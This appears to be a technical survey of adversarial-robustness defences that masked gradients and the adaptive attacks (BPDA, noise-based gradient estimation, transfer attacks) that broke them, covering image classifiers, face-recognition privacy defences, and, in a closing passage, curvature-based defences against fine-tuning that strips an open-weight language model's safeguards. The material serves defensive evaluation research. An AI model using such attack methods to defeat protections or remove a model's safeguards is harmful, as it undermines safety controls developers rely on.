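Thermometer encoding shows how a broken gradient can undermine adversarial training. It turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, with a one for every threshold the value exceeds, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers built a special attack for these codes, which left 50% accuracy, but BPDA with a gradual ramp in place of each jump left 0%. They also used their attack for adversarial training and claimed 80%, but the network had learned to resist a weak attack. BPDA reduced its accuracy to 30%, below the roughly 50% of adversarial training without the encoding.

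### An activation that jumps

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, knew about these attacks and still chose to break gradients on purpose. They replaced every ReLU in a network with a k-winners-take-all (k-WTA) activation, which keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero:

$$\phi_k(y)_j = \begin{cases} y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest entries of } y\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

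Layers differ in size, so k is a fixed share of each layer's outputs, given by the sparsity ratio γ. The strongest results came from keeping 10% of the outputs.

Suppose a k-winners-take-all activation with k = 2 receives the values 2.00, 1.01 and 1.00. It keeps the first two and sets the third to zero. If the next layer multiplies the second value by 5 and the third by −5, together they contribute 5.05. If a tiny change to the image then raises the third value to 1.02, it displaces the second, and the contribution becomes −5.10. With ReLU, the same change would have moved the contribution only from 0.05 to −0.05. In general, when value j displaces value i, the next layer's input jumps by (W_j − W_i)y*, where W_i and W_j are the weights attached to the two values and y* is their shared size at the moment of the swap. Keeping fewer values makes y* larger, which makes the jump larger.

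A k-WTA network is linear on each small region of the input space, like a ReLU network, but its output jumps at the boundaries between regions, whereas a ReLU network's output is continuous there.

### The case for breaking gradients on purpose

Research suggested that accurate classifiers will always have adversarial examples, so Xiao and colleagues proposed making them hard to find instead of trying to remove them. They thought earlier attempts had failed because attackers could still approximate the hidden gradient. BPDA would need a smooth approximation of k-WTA, and they knew of none. Even if one existed, the attacker would have to use it in every layer, and the researchers expected the errors to build up until the gradient was useless.

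They also proved that the jumps are dense in a sufficiently wide layer with random weights. Almost any change to the input changes which values survive, except making the whole image brighter or darker by a constant factor. The required width grows with the number of pixel values and as the change gets smaller. For a typical CIFAR-10 image and changes as large as 8/255 allows, the required width is over a hundred million units even if the formula's unspecified constant is only 1. The theorem therefore describes a tendency and does not cover networks of practical size. It also concerns only how often the surface jumps, which does not rule out a large number of adversarial examples.

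A second theorem concerns why such a network can still learn. In a wide enough layer, different training images activate separate sets of units, so training can adjust the weights for each image almost independently. Averaging the loss over many images also evens out its jumps as the weights change.

The evaluation used PGD with 40 steps and three other gradient attacks with 20 steps or iterations each. These were the lowest accuracies on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.031, with γ = 0.1:

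| Network and training | ReLU | k-WTA |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary training | 0.0% | 13.1% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 43.6% | 50.7% |
| ResNet-18, TRADES | 49.8% | 55.0% |
| DenseNet-121, adversarial training | 46.3% | 52.4% |

Accuracy on unaltered images fell by 2.6 to 4.6 points. Xiao and colleagues also tested adversarial examples made on other networks. Against the adversarially trained ResNet-18, the most effective of these came from an independently trained copy and reduced accuracy to 67.2%. White-box attacks reduced it further, so Xiao and colleagues concluded that k-WTA did not have the weakness to black-box attacks that Athalye and colleagues had found in other defences.

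That conclusion assumes that transferred examples are a strong black-box attack, which Tramèr and colleagues disputed in their 2020 study of adaptive attacks. Two networks with the same architecture can differ a lot internally after separate training. The best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely disprove a claim of 50% robust accuracy. Xiao and colleagues had not tried any attack that repeatedly queries the defended network itself. Two of their gradient attacks also minimized the ℓ2 distance, although the defence's limit was on the largest change to any pixel value.

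### Estimating the slope from many nearby points

Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps instead of 40 on the published ResNet-18 models. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then plotted the gap between the top two logits along a random direction, over at most 0.1% of the pixel range. The gap stayed roughly constant between jumps to new levels. The gradient at any one point therefore describes only a small plateau, and the jumps account for most of the change in loss.

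The solution is to ignore individual plateaus and estimate the slope over a wider area. The attacker adds random noise δ to the image, with a standard deviation σ, and looks for the direction that raises the average loss of the noisy copies. This average is smooth even if the loss itself jumps. Its gradient can be estimated from loss values alone, using M noisy copies in opposite pairs:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_\delta\left[L(x+\delta)\right] \approx \frac{1}{\sigma^2 M}\sum_{j=1}^{M/2}\left(L(x+\delta_j)-L(x-\delta_j)\right)\delta_j$$

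If the loss is higher at x + δ than at x − δ, the pair moves the gradient estimate towards δ. In the rounding example, the gradient at 0.52 is zero, but the loss is 2.1 at 0.57 and 0.1 at 0.47. Dividing the difference of 2 by the distance of 0.1 gives 20, which is the slope of the classifier behind the rounding step. BPDA recovered the same slope, but the attacker had to know where the rounding was and what to replace it with.

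In the full version of the 2020 study by Tramèr and colleagues, the formula for the estimate averages gradients at the noisy points, while the shorter conference version describes finite differences, as in the formula above. The difference matters when the loss has jumps. In the rounding example, the gradient is zero at almost every point, so an average of gradients would also be zero, whereas finite differences include the jumps.

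The attack ran for 100 steps and used 20,000 noisy points per step, with a noise standard deviation of 8/255. That is two million evaluations per image, far more than a standard attack needs. SPSA also estimates slopes from nearby outputs but had done no better than PGD against logit pairing, so the number and spread of the points probably matter a great deal.

Accuracy fell from 13.1% to 0% for the ordinarily trained ResNet-18, and from 50.0% to 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. Xiao and colleagues had themselves measured 43.6% accuracy under attack for the same network with ReLU and adversarial training. The k-WTA activation had therefore removed almost all the benefit of adversarial training. As with thermometer encoding, the training attack was probably too weak. It followed a misleading gradient for eight steps, so it rarely found the worst-case inputs for the network to train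 on.

### Where AutoAttack's parts disagree

Croce and Hein tested the adversarially trained DenseNet-121, for which Xiao and colleagues had claimed 52.4%. The four attacks in AutoAttack gave very different results:

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 79.28% |
| FAB | 79.28% |
| PGD, cross-entropy loss | 39.99% |
| PGD, targeted DLR loss | 32.34% |
| Square Attack | 20.44% |
| All four combined | 18.50% |

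FAB found no adversarial examples, because its linear approximation of this network holds only in a tiny region. This was FAB's worst failure among the 49 models without random components. The two versions of PGD use gradients from the same surface, but their large early steps may sometimes have reached misclassified inputs by chance, as the 400-step attack on ResNet-18 seemed to do.

Changing the loss exposed SOAR but helped much less here. The targeted DLR attack was 8 points stronger than the cross-entropy one, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients, was another 12 points stronger. This fits the diagnosis that the gradients of the logits are broken, not just those of the cross-entropy loss.

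AutoAttack's combined figure of 18.50% refutes the original claim but still overstates the network's robustness. When Croce and Hein ran Square Attack with 10,000 queries and ten restarts, instead of 5,000 queries and one run, accuracy on 500 images fell to 8.0%.

### Compressing the image first

In 2018, Athalye and colleagues broke defences that transform the input, including JPEG compression. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether newer compressors, which are neural networks, make better defences. Each one compresses and decompresses an ImageNet photograph before a standard classifier labels it. This is meant to discard the attacker's changes along with other fine detail.

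Some of these compressors are designed only to keep the output close to the original image. Others are also designed for realism, meaning the output should look like a natural photograph, so they replace lost detail, such as the texture of leaves, with plausible detail. One of these, CRDR, has an adjustable level of realism, so the researchers could vary realism within a single network.

They ran PGD for ten steps in four ways. The first attacked the classifier alone and ignored the compressor. The second used the compressor's own gradients, with a smooth approximation in the case of JPEG. The last two were forms of BPDA, with either the identity function or a separate network trained to imitate the compressor as the stand-in. These are the accuracies of a ResNet-50 at a radius of 4/255:

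| Compressor | No attack | Classifier only | Own gradients | Identity | Trained stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.73% | 48.76% | 78.84% | 10.94% | 0.98% |
| JPEG | 70.30% | 65.68% | 8.72% | 18.70% | 5.19% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.02% | 44.92% | 16.30% | 39.36% | 28.96% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.72% | 59.80% | 35.88% | 56.36% | 47.62% |

Hyperprior, a learned compressor without a realism objective, is a classic case of masked gradients. The white-box attack had no effect, while an attacker who didn't know the compressor existed cut accuracy by 30 points. In a 400-step attack, replacing Hyperprior's gradient with random numbers gave an accuracy of 79.22%, compared with 78.92% for the real gradient, so the real gradient was of almost no use to the attacker. Using the trained stand-in removed almost all of the defence's protection.

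CRDR's own gradients, by contrast, produced a stronger attack than either stand-in, as one would expect if they are useful. Another adaptive attack, which took gradients from CRDR at a different realism setting, lowered the high-realism figure only from 35.88% to 34.50%. Räber and colleagues concluded that realism makes a compressor harder to attack and that this is not due to gradient masking.

The ten-step figures are much too high, however. On 5,000 images at the same radius, accuracy with high realism fell from 36.10% after ten steps to 20.84% after 100 and 19.22% after 400. At 8/255 it fell from 24.36% to 6.46%. By 400 steps, accuracy had nearly levelled off at the smaller radius but was still falling at the larger one. The loss surface was also about six times more variable with CRDR than for the classifier alone, at both realism settings. Räber and colleagues accept that this may reflect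 some masking, but note that higher realism did not increase it.

High realism still has an advantage under the longer attack. At 4/255 and 400 steps, the low-realism version kept 7.68% accuracy. Part of the gap arises because low realism damages the images, which lowers accuracy even without an attack, from 62.02% to 46.14% in this test. As a share of the accuracy without an attack, high realism preserved 31% and low realism 17%.

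It is less clear how much of the remaining 19% is real robustness. The attacks on the classifier all maximized cross-entropy, and attacks on the logits, especially those that target one wrong class at a time, have often lowered such figures further. Estimating gradients from many nearby points would also be a useful test, but it would take a lot of computation on images of this size. Räber and colleagues also put CRDR in front of eleven of the most robust classifiers on RobustBench, and it lowered the accuracy of every one. In 2018, PixelDefend had likewise failed to improve an adversarially trained classifier.

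## Two defences of 2024 that looked strong under standard tests

Most of the defences in the previous section broke gradients with rounding, discontinuities or randomness, which an attacker who reads the code can find and replace. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) severely masked gradients with a small differentiable network that used none of these. When they also chose at random between several models, AutoAttack failed almost completely. SABRE, a defence published the same year, looked robust because of a mistake in the code that tested it.

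### A front end that barely changes the image

The small network is a front end that processes the image before an ordinary classifier, the backbone, labels it. Boytsov and colleagues used DnCNN, a convolutional network designed to remove noise from photographs. It computes a correction r(x), and a skip connection adds back the original image x, so the backbone receives f(x) = x + r(x). Skip connections usually help gradients pass through deep networks, so this design should, if anything, make attacks easier.

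The recipe is adversarial training with PGD and cross-entropy, but it updates only the front end and freezes the backbone's weights. The learning rate is tiny, around 10⁻⁶, and training lasts at most one epoch, whereas ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR images takes dozens. Boytsov and colleagues tried the recipe on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with several ResNets and with vision transformers (ViT), a newer type of image classifier. It produced masked gradients every time, and accuracy on unaltered images stayed close to the backbone's.

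### Why a differentiable network can mask gradients

By the chain rule, the input gradient of the combined model is:

$$\nabla_x L(f(x)) = \left(I + J_r(x)\right)^\top \nabla_u L(u)\,\Big|_{u=f(x)}$$

Here L(u) is the backbone's loss on an image u, I is the identity matrix, and J_r is the matrix of derivatives of the correction. If J_r were close to zero, an attacker would get the backbone's own gradient. But a correction can be small everywhere and still have large derivatives.

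Suppose the input is a single pixel value x, the backbone's loss rises with a slope of 1, and the front end adds the correction r(x) = 0.001 sin(10,000x). The correction never changes the pixel by more than 0.001, about a quarter of a brightness level. The slope of the combined loss is 1 + 10 cos(10,000x), which ranges from −9 to 11 and has the wrong sign at about 47% of points. A PGD step of 2/255 crosses about twelve ripples, so the gradient before the step does not predict the gradient after it. Yet moving the pixel by the full 8/255 still raises the loss by almost as much as it would without the front end, so the adversarial example still exists. The loss is also mathematically smooth, with a correct derivative at every point.

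Boytsov and colleagues did not identify the mechanism in their networks, but their measurements are consistent with this explanation. They recorded the gradients during 50-step PGD on 500 images, with and without the front end. In both cases, no gradients were infinite or undefined, and only 10–30% of the values were below 0.01 in absolute value, so the gradient had not vanished as it does in defensive distillation. The main difference was that the extreme values were 10 to 100 times larger with the front end.

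The training objective can reward such ripples because it allows the same kind of degenerate minimum as single-step adversarial training. The front end is allowed to change very little and the classifier behind it is fixed, so there are few ways to achieve real robustness, and a slight ripple is much easier to learn.

### Attacks on single models

Standard gradient attacks hardly worked. These are accuracies for single models with a front end and a backbone that had only ordinary training. The radius is 8/255 on the CIFAR datasets and 4/255 on ImageNet:

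| Attack | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, ViT | CIFAR-100, ViT | ImageNet, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 97% | 84% | 82% |
| PGD, 50 steps, five restarts | 88% | 96% | 80% | 79% |
| AutoAttack's gradient attacks | 75% | 85% | 59% | 48% |
| Square Attack | 1% | 1% | 3% | 21% |
| Zero-order PGD | 5% | 10% | 8% | 62% |
| Adaptive attack | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |

Without the front end, the same PGD attack reduces all four backbones to 0% or 1% accuracy. AutoAttack's gradient attacks include FAB, which is unaffected by shifting or rescaling the logits, but that does not help when the gradient's direction is wrong.

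Like the attack on k-WTA, zero-order PGD estimates the gradient from differences in loss, but it moves groups of pixel values up and down by a fixed distance instead of adding random noise. This works if the distance is longer than the ripples. In the one-pixel example, comparing the losses 0.01 above and below the input gives a slope between 0.9 and 1.1, which always has the right sign.

The ImageNet figures are high mainly because large images are hard to attack without gradients, and masking has little to do with it. Without the front end, the same ViT kept 18% accuracy under Square Attack and 60% under zero-order PGD, and adding the front end made almost no difference to either attack.

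Boytsov and colleagues' adaptive attack relied on the front end's output being nearly identical to its input. They ran PGD for ten steps from five starting points, but took the gradient from the backbone alone, a form of the BPDA technique described in the previous section. This took much less computation than AutoAttack and reduced accuracy to almost zero on every dataset. A simpler version, which needs no access to the front end, generates adversarial examples on the bare backbone and passes them to the full model.

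### Adding a random choice between models

Square Attack was the only part of AutoAttack that broke the single models, so a defence that also stopped Square Attack could pass the whole suite. Boytsov and colleagues combined three models and let the system pick one of them at random each time it answered a query or computed a gradient. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the two measures had these effects on accuracy:

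| Model | PGD | Square Attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 0% | 1% | not needed |
| One model with a front end | 88% | 1% | 0% |
| Three models at random | 2% | 76% | not needed |
| Three models at random, with front ends | 89% | 74% | 3% |

The front end stops gradient attacks and the random choice stops black-box ones. Neither makes the classifier much harder to fool.

Choosing a model at random for each query disrupts Square Attack because the attack keeps a change only if the result beats its best so far. Suppose an image's correct class leads by 2 in one model's logits, by 5 in another's and by 8 in the third's. Once the first model has been used, the attack's best result is a lead of 2. It will then reject a useful change that cuts each lead by 0.1 unless the first model is chosen again, which has a probability of one third. Zero-order PGD has a similar problem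 because the two losses it compares usually come from different models.

An attacker could reduce this noise by averaging many answers to the same query, but this would take more queries. A white-box attacker doesn't need to, because they have the weights and can attack each of the three models separately.

The three models in each of these ensembles share an architecture, and an adversarial example for one usually fools the other two, which is why plain PGD beat the ensembles without front ends. Some random ensembles are harder to attack. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* had already shown that common PGD attacks can fall short against them and had broken them with an adaptive attack.

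### Near-record scores under AutoAttack

AutoAttack has a separate version for defences with random components. It averages the gradient over 20 random draws, an application of the EOT technique from the previous section, but leaves out Square Attack. Boytsov and colleagues added Square Attack back, so they tested the ensembles with a stronger suite than the package recommends. These are their best ensembles with ordinary backbones, next to the best robust accuracy on RobustBench at the time without and with extra training data:

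| Dataset | No attack | AutoAttack | Adaptive attack | Best on RobustBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96% | 74% | 5% | 66.6% / 71.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 86% | 54% | 3% | 36.9% / 42.7% |
| ImageNet | 82% | 63% | 0% | 59.6% / not listed |

The tests used only 500 images for the CIFAR datasets and 200 for ImageNet, so the AutoAttack figures have margins of error of 5 to 9 points. Errors of that size could change whether the ensembles beat the record, but they could not explain the gap between the two attacks.

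On CIFAR-10, Boytsov and colleagues also put front ends before backbones that had gone through adversarial training at different radii. Here the adaptive attack is the transfer from the bare backbone, and all attacks use a radius of 8/255:

| Backbone's training radius | Single model, AutoAttack | Single model, adaptive | Ensemble, AutoAttack | Ensemble, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 41.0% | 15.2% | 90.8% | 18.2% |
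| 4/255 | 56.4% | 32.6% | 89.0% | 35.6% |
| 8/255 | 60.8% | 43.6% | 80.2% | 45.2% |

The ensemble that scored 90.8% under AutoAttack would have led RobustBench by almost 20 points, but under a better attack at least four in five of its answers were wrong. AutoAttack also ranked the least robust of the three ensembles first. Its scores were within about 5 points of the ensembles' accuracy on unaltered images (94.4%, 92.2% and 84.8%), so it was measuring little more than ordinary accuracy.

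The results for the single models cast more doubt on AutoAttack in one respect. These models have no random component, so the full standard suite applies to them, including Square Attack, yet AutoAttack still overstated their robustness by 17 to 26 points. The scores of 41% to 61% were too low to attract much attention, but a reader could not have known from them that the true figures were so much lower.

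### What Boytsov and colleagues conclude about AutoAttack

RobustBench does not accept models with random components, so the 90.8% could not have entered its ranking. Boytsov and colleagues argue that the problem still matters in practice, because many researchers run AutoAttack on their own defences. When AutoAttack detects randomness, it prints an easily overlooked warning that suggests the version without Square Attack. They missed this problem themselves at first. A model can also become random by accident if someone leaves it in training mode, where some networks randomly switch off units.

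To check whether AutoAttack fails on random ensembles in general, they built ensembles from a ResNet-152, a WideResNet and a ViT, all adversarially trained and without front ends. Plain PGD left these ensembles with 64% to 67% accuracy, well above the 30% to 52% that their members averaged when attacked one at a time. AutoAttack reduced the ensembles to between 29% and 47%, slightly below their members' average. Averaging over random draws therefore works when each model's gradient is useful, but not when every gradient in the average is misleading.

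They conclude that automatic suites are a useful baseline, but that a claim of robustness needs an attack designed with complete knowledge of the model. Boytsov and colleagues state in the 2025 journal version that their main aim was to expose weaknesses in AutoAttack, not to propose a defence. Croce and Hein likewise presented AutoAttack as a minimum test. The new evidence shows that a defence can pass that test by a wide margin without being robust, and that building such a defence takes little effort.

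These models do not show how often such failures occur among real proposals, because Boytsov and colleagues built them as a demonstration. But there was at least one other case in 2024, "Ensemble everything everywhere", which combines a model's intermediate representations of an image at several noisy resolutions. *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024) found that this defence was not robust, although it had withstood several state-of-the-art attacks and the perturbations they produced looked like the target class, which many people would take as a sign of robustness. As with JARN, gradients that resembled recognizable objects were poor evidence of robustness.

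### SABRE and its impossible results

*Sabre* (Diallo and Patras, 2024) also proposed cleaning the input before it reaches an ordinary classifier. The defence first applies adaptive spectral filtering, which aims to remove the attacker's noise by filtering the input's frequencies, which range from broad shapes to fine detail. A neural network then reconstructs the input from what is left. Diallo and Patras presented the defence as robust to white-box attackers at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference.

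Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, pointed out that two of the published results could not be right. The first was an accuracy of more than 60% on MNIST at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so an attacker at this radius can turn every digit into the same plain grey image, with all pixels at 0.5. The model has to give that image a single label, which is correct for only about one digit in ten, so no defence can score much above 10%.

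The other result was an accuracy of 94% under attack and 83% without one. An attacker could have brought accuracy down to 83% by leaving the inputs unchanged, so the attack in the evaluation was weaker than doing nothing. Diallo and Patras replied that the defence removes noise from the inputs and so makes the classifier more accurate. That might explain why cleaning helps in general, but it cannot explain why attacked images would be easier to classify than unaltered ones, since SABRE cleans both.

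Reviewers had missed similar errors before. Carlini describes a defence from the previous year's conference whose evaluation reported that attacks succeeded only about 30% of the time at a radius of 2.5. An attacker can replace any image with any other at a radius of 1, so attacks at 2.5 should always succeed.

### Three small changes to the code

Carlini found the cause in SABRE's evaluation code, which wrapped the entire cleaning step in BPDA. The step's real gradient guided the attack better than BPDA's approximation, as was also true of the compressor CRDR. Removing the wrapper, a one-line change, reduced robust accuracy to 0%.

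Carlini reports that Diallo and Patras said their first code release had been incomplete and published a new version. The new code included a function, not described in their paper, that rounds values to a number of decimal places set by the radius. At 8/255, the formula gives one decimal place, as in the rounding example in the previous section. This time the evaluation took the gradient through the rounding function, although it needed BPDA there. Carlini wrapped the function in BPDA, again by changing one line, and accuracy fell below the baseline.

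Diallo and Patras then said that this version also needed an adjustment to work on CIFAR-10. Carlini wrote to them six times over six weeks and asked the conference's programme chairs for help, but received neither a description of the adjustment nor code for it. Carlini published the account on 6 May 2024. The code arrived in late May and changed about 300 lines of the repository. Carlini commented out one line during the attack, and accuracy went back to 0%.

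| Version of SABRE | Change to the evaluation | Robust accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Original release | Remove BPDA from the cleaning step | 0% |
| First revision | Add BPDA to the rounding function | Below the baseline |
| Second revision | Comment out one line during the attack | 0% |

Diallo and Patras said they left the additional details out of their paper because the details were not fundamental to the method and conference papers have limited space. Carlini objected that if the defence is supposed to work without the new component, the first attack refutes it, and if it depends on the component, the paper should have described it. The objection is strong because the original version kept no accuracy under attack.

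Carlini's post gives only his side of the correspondence, and Diallo and Patras might describe the delays differently. Whether the attacks work does not depend on his account. For the first two, the post shows the exact lines of code before and after the change, so anyone with the code can repeat the attacks.

### Two causes and the checks that would have exposed them

PGD used correct gradients on the front-end models, but training had shaped the loss surface so that those gradients were misleading. A second team with its own correct implementation of PGD would have measured the same high accuracy. In SABRE's original release, the model had useful gradients, but the attack used the wrong ones. Another team would probably have found this problem on the first attempt if it had written its own attack using the model's real gradient.

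The revised SABRE falls between the two. Its rounding function made the gradient less useful, so the masking was part of the defence. The mistake was testing it without an attack adapted to rounding.

Comparing the gradient with measured differences in loss would help separate these causes. The tester moves the input a very short distance along some direction, divides the change in loss by the distance, and compares the result with the slope from the attack code. In SABRE's original release, the two should have disagreed, because BPDA replaces the real slope with a stand-in. In the front-end models, they should agree over very short distances and disagree over distances as long as a PGD step. A disagreement is a reason to try the attack both with and without the stand-in, but it doesn't prove there is an error, because a well-chosen stand-in also produces one.

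A check needing much less computation would have revealed a problem in both cases. Boytsov and colleagues increased the perturbation radius to 1, and gradient attacks still did not reduce the front-end models' accuracy to zero. SABRE's MNIST result at a radius of 0.5 was impossible for a similar reason, and it was already in a published figure. Both results prove that the attack failed, though they don't identify the cause.

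For the single front-end models, comparing black-box with gradient attacks would also have exposed the weakness. Square Attack reduced ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 1%, while 50-step PGD left it at 88%. Zero-order PGD was also far stronger than ordinary PGD on the front-end models. On three ResNets with normal adversarial training it was weaker, leaving 53% to 65% accuracy compared with 42% to 53% for ordinary PGD. The comparison fails for the ensembles because the random choice of members weakens the black-box attack too. A tester would have to switch off the random choice and attack each member separately, or bypass the front ends and attack the backbones.

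## Two cases of 2026 outside image classification

The defences described so far try to stop an attacker from changing a classifier's answer. Two studies published in 2026 tested defences with other aims. Some are meant to protect the privacy of the photographs used to train a face recognition model, and others to stop people from retraining a published language model for harmful purposes. Attackers in both fields use gradients, and defences in each had looked strong against one standard gradient-based attack.

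### Reconstructing faces by following gradients

A model inversion attack tries to recover what a model's training data looked like. In the usual test, the attacker has the weights of a network that recognizes several hundred people and wants a recognizable picture of one of them. The attacker also has a generator G, a network trained on photographs of other people, which turns a list of numbers z into a realistic face. Starting from a random z, the attack repeatedly adjusts it so that the classifier T becomes more confident that the face belongs to the target person c. By the chain rule, the gradient it follows is:

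$$\nabla_z L(T(G(z)),c) = J_G(z)^\top\, \nabla_x L(T(x),c)\,\Big|_{x=G(z)}$$

J_G is the matrix of the generator's derivatives. The other factor is the classifier's input gradient, which PGD also uses, although here the attacker uses it to lower the loss for a chosen class. A defence that makes this gradient useless can stop the attack even though the network still contains all the information about the faces.

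Several defences interfere with the gradient. Negative label smoothing (NegLS) gives the wrong classes slightly negative target probabilities during training, which makes the network overconfident. Struppek and Hintersdorf (2023), in *Be Careful What You Smooth For*, reported that NegLS beat the best defences of the time, while ordinary label smoothing made leakage worse. RoLSS removes a skip connection late in the network to disrupt gradient flow. For each person, Trap-MID plants a hidden pattern that the network classifies as that person, so the attack moves towards the pattern instead of the face.

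### A link between robustness and leakage

Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, found that three other defences traded robustness for privacy. They measured leakage as the share of reconstructions that a separate classifier recognized as the target person. A formula using only the models' accuracy on unaltered images and under AutoAttack predicted this leakage with a pseudo-R² of 0.952, where 1 is a perfect fit. The attack radii were at most 0.6/255 because every model's accuracy fell to zero at 8/255.

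They attribute this to networks relying partly on non-robust features, which are patterns that help to predict the class but are too faint for people to see. A network that depends on these features is easy to fool, but a face reconstructed from them doesn't look like anyone. When they deliberately trained a network to rely on such features, a method they call AT-AT, leakage fell from 84% to 6.5%.

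The defences that interfere with gradients did not fit this pattern. At a radius of about 0.13/255, a NegLS network kept 78.4% accuracy, not far below the undefended network's 85.3%, so it should have leaked a lot. But the standard attack succeeded 10.5% of the time against it, compared with 82.3% against the undefended network.

### The adaptive evaluation

Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, followed this up by testing whether such networks were private or the attack had just failed. They compared 13 kinds of model: nine defences, an undefended network, two adversarially trained networks and one trained with MixUp, which blends pairs of images. They kept the generator and the trained models fixed, changing only the attack's loss and raising its learning rate tenfold.

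One version of the attack uses cross-entropy. The other adds negative smoothing, taken from NegLS, which raises the target person's label value from 1 to about 1.05. The derivative of the loss with respect to the target's logit is p_c − q_c, where p_c is the model's probability for the target and q_c is the label value. As the model becomes certain, this derivative approaches zero if q_c = 1 but stays near −0.05 if q_c = 1.05, so the second version can keep refining the face.

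These are the leakage rates for a ResNet-152 on two sets of celebrity photographs, first under the standard attack and then under the strongest of the three. TL-DMI, one of the three defences in the original formula, trains only the deeper layers on the private photographs:

| Model | FaceScrub | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.3% → 96.9% | 45.9% → 69.5% |
| NegLS | 10.5% → 69.2% | 34.0% → 35.9% |
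| Trap-MID | 40.1% → 87.3% | 9.2% → 30.2% |
| RoLSS | 47.4% → 63.1% | 4.6% → 7.2% |
| TL-DMI | 15.1% → 45.9% | 28.1% → 51.3% |
| AT-AT | 5.8% → 5.8% | 4.9% → 5.5% |

On FaceScrub, leakage rose by a factor of 1.16 to 6.59 for every model except AT-AT. The undefended network also leaked more, so the standard attack had been too weak in general. Most of the defences still gave some protection compared with the undefended network. According to Smith and colleagues, the original evaluation of NegLS tested a different loss and a higher learning rate only separately. Combining cross-entropy with the higher rate raised NegLS's leakage to 46.7%.

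The NegLS result looks more like a failure of the optimizer than a lack of useful gradients. Even while the standard attack was failing, plots of the gradient showed the outlines of eyes, a nose and a mouth. But the same changes to the attack barely affected NegLS on CelebA. When applied to a second inversion attack, IF-GMI, the changes raised NegLS's leakage on FaceScrub from 8.7% to 53.2% and gave little or no improvement against the other models. A better attack might therefore find more leakage.

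### How far the link was restored

Smith and colleagues fitted the formula again on 16 models, covering no defence and the three original defences, and used it to predict the leakage of 32 others. They also changed how they scored the reconstructions. The usual scoring classifier may itself rely on non-robust features, so they trained a second one adversarially. On identical reconstructions from the more strongly adversarially trained network, the usual classifier recognized 43.0% and the new one 90.1%. These are the results for the 32 models that played no part in the fitting:

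| Attack | Pseudo-R², usual scoring | Pseudo-R², robust scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.598 | 0.701 |
| Strongest of three | 0.655 | 0.740 |

Changing the scoring improved the prediction more than changing the attack did, so failed optimization explains only part of the apparent break. With both changes, the fit on the 16 original models fell from 0.818 to 0.672. The link now covers more kinds of model, but it is weaker than it appeared from the original 0.952.

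Trap-MID remains hard to explain. On FaceScrub, its ResNet-152 had almost the same robust accuracy as TL-DMI's at all three radii, but leaked nearly twice as much under the strongest attack. AT-AT fits the theory better, since it preserved privacy under every attack tried and had zero robust accuracy at a radius of 0.13/255.

### Why curvature controls the speed of retraining

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight language model and train it further. This fine-tuning can remove the model's safeguards or restore dangerous knowledge that the developer had removed. Some defences alter the weights before release to make harmful fine-tuning slow or unstable. For these defences, the relevant curvature is with respect to the weights, whereas CURE and LLR penalize curvature with respect to the input.

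Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, published in February, analyse these defences as ways of slowing gradient descent. A loss with two weights shows the principle:

$$L(a,b) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sigma_1 a^2 + \sigma_2 b^2\right)$$

The Hessian's eigenvalues are σ₁ and σ₂. Each step with learning rate η multiplies a by 1 − ησ₁ and b by 1 − ησ₂. Suppose σ₁ = 100 and σ₂ = 1. With a learning rate of 0.03, a is multiplied by −2 at every step and training diverges. A rate of 0.01 is safe, but b then shrinks by only 1% per step. The steepest direction limits the learning rate, and the flat direction then takes a long time:

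| Largest curvature σ₁ | Learning rate 1/σ₁ | Steps to cut b to 1% of its starting value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 44 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 459 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 4,603 |

For a general loss, L is the largest rate at which the gradient can change, and it is at least as large as the Hessian's largest singular value. Standard theory gives a number of steps sufficient to reach a chosen accuracy. In the bounds that Rosati and colleagues use, this number grows with L² for ordinary gradient descent and with √L for the best first-order (gradient-only) method. These are worst-case guarantees, so a large L does not prove that retraining a particular model will be slow.

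A defender could also try to trap training in a bad local minimum or start it far from any harmful solution. Rosati and colleagues consider both unpromising, because such minima are rare and hard to find, and pre-trained weights are already close to good solutions for many tasks, so curvature is the remaining option.

### Raising curvature without changing the model's answers

Their main theorem connects the Hessian to the model's weight matrices. A block of the Hessian can often be written as a product ABC, where B is one of these matrices and A and C depend on the other layers and the data. The largest singular value of B, the most that it can stretch any vector, then sets a floor under the Hessian's:

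$$\sigma_{\max}(H) \;\ge\; \cos\varphi\,\cos\psi \; s_A\, s_C \; \sigma_{\max}(B)$$

Here σ_max is the largest singular value, s_A and s_C are singular values of A and C, and the angles φ and ψ measure how well the three matrices align. A defender can therefore raise the curvature by enlarging singular values, but the bound is weak when the matrices are poorly aligned.

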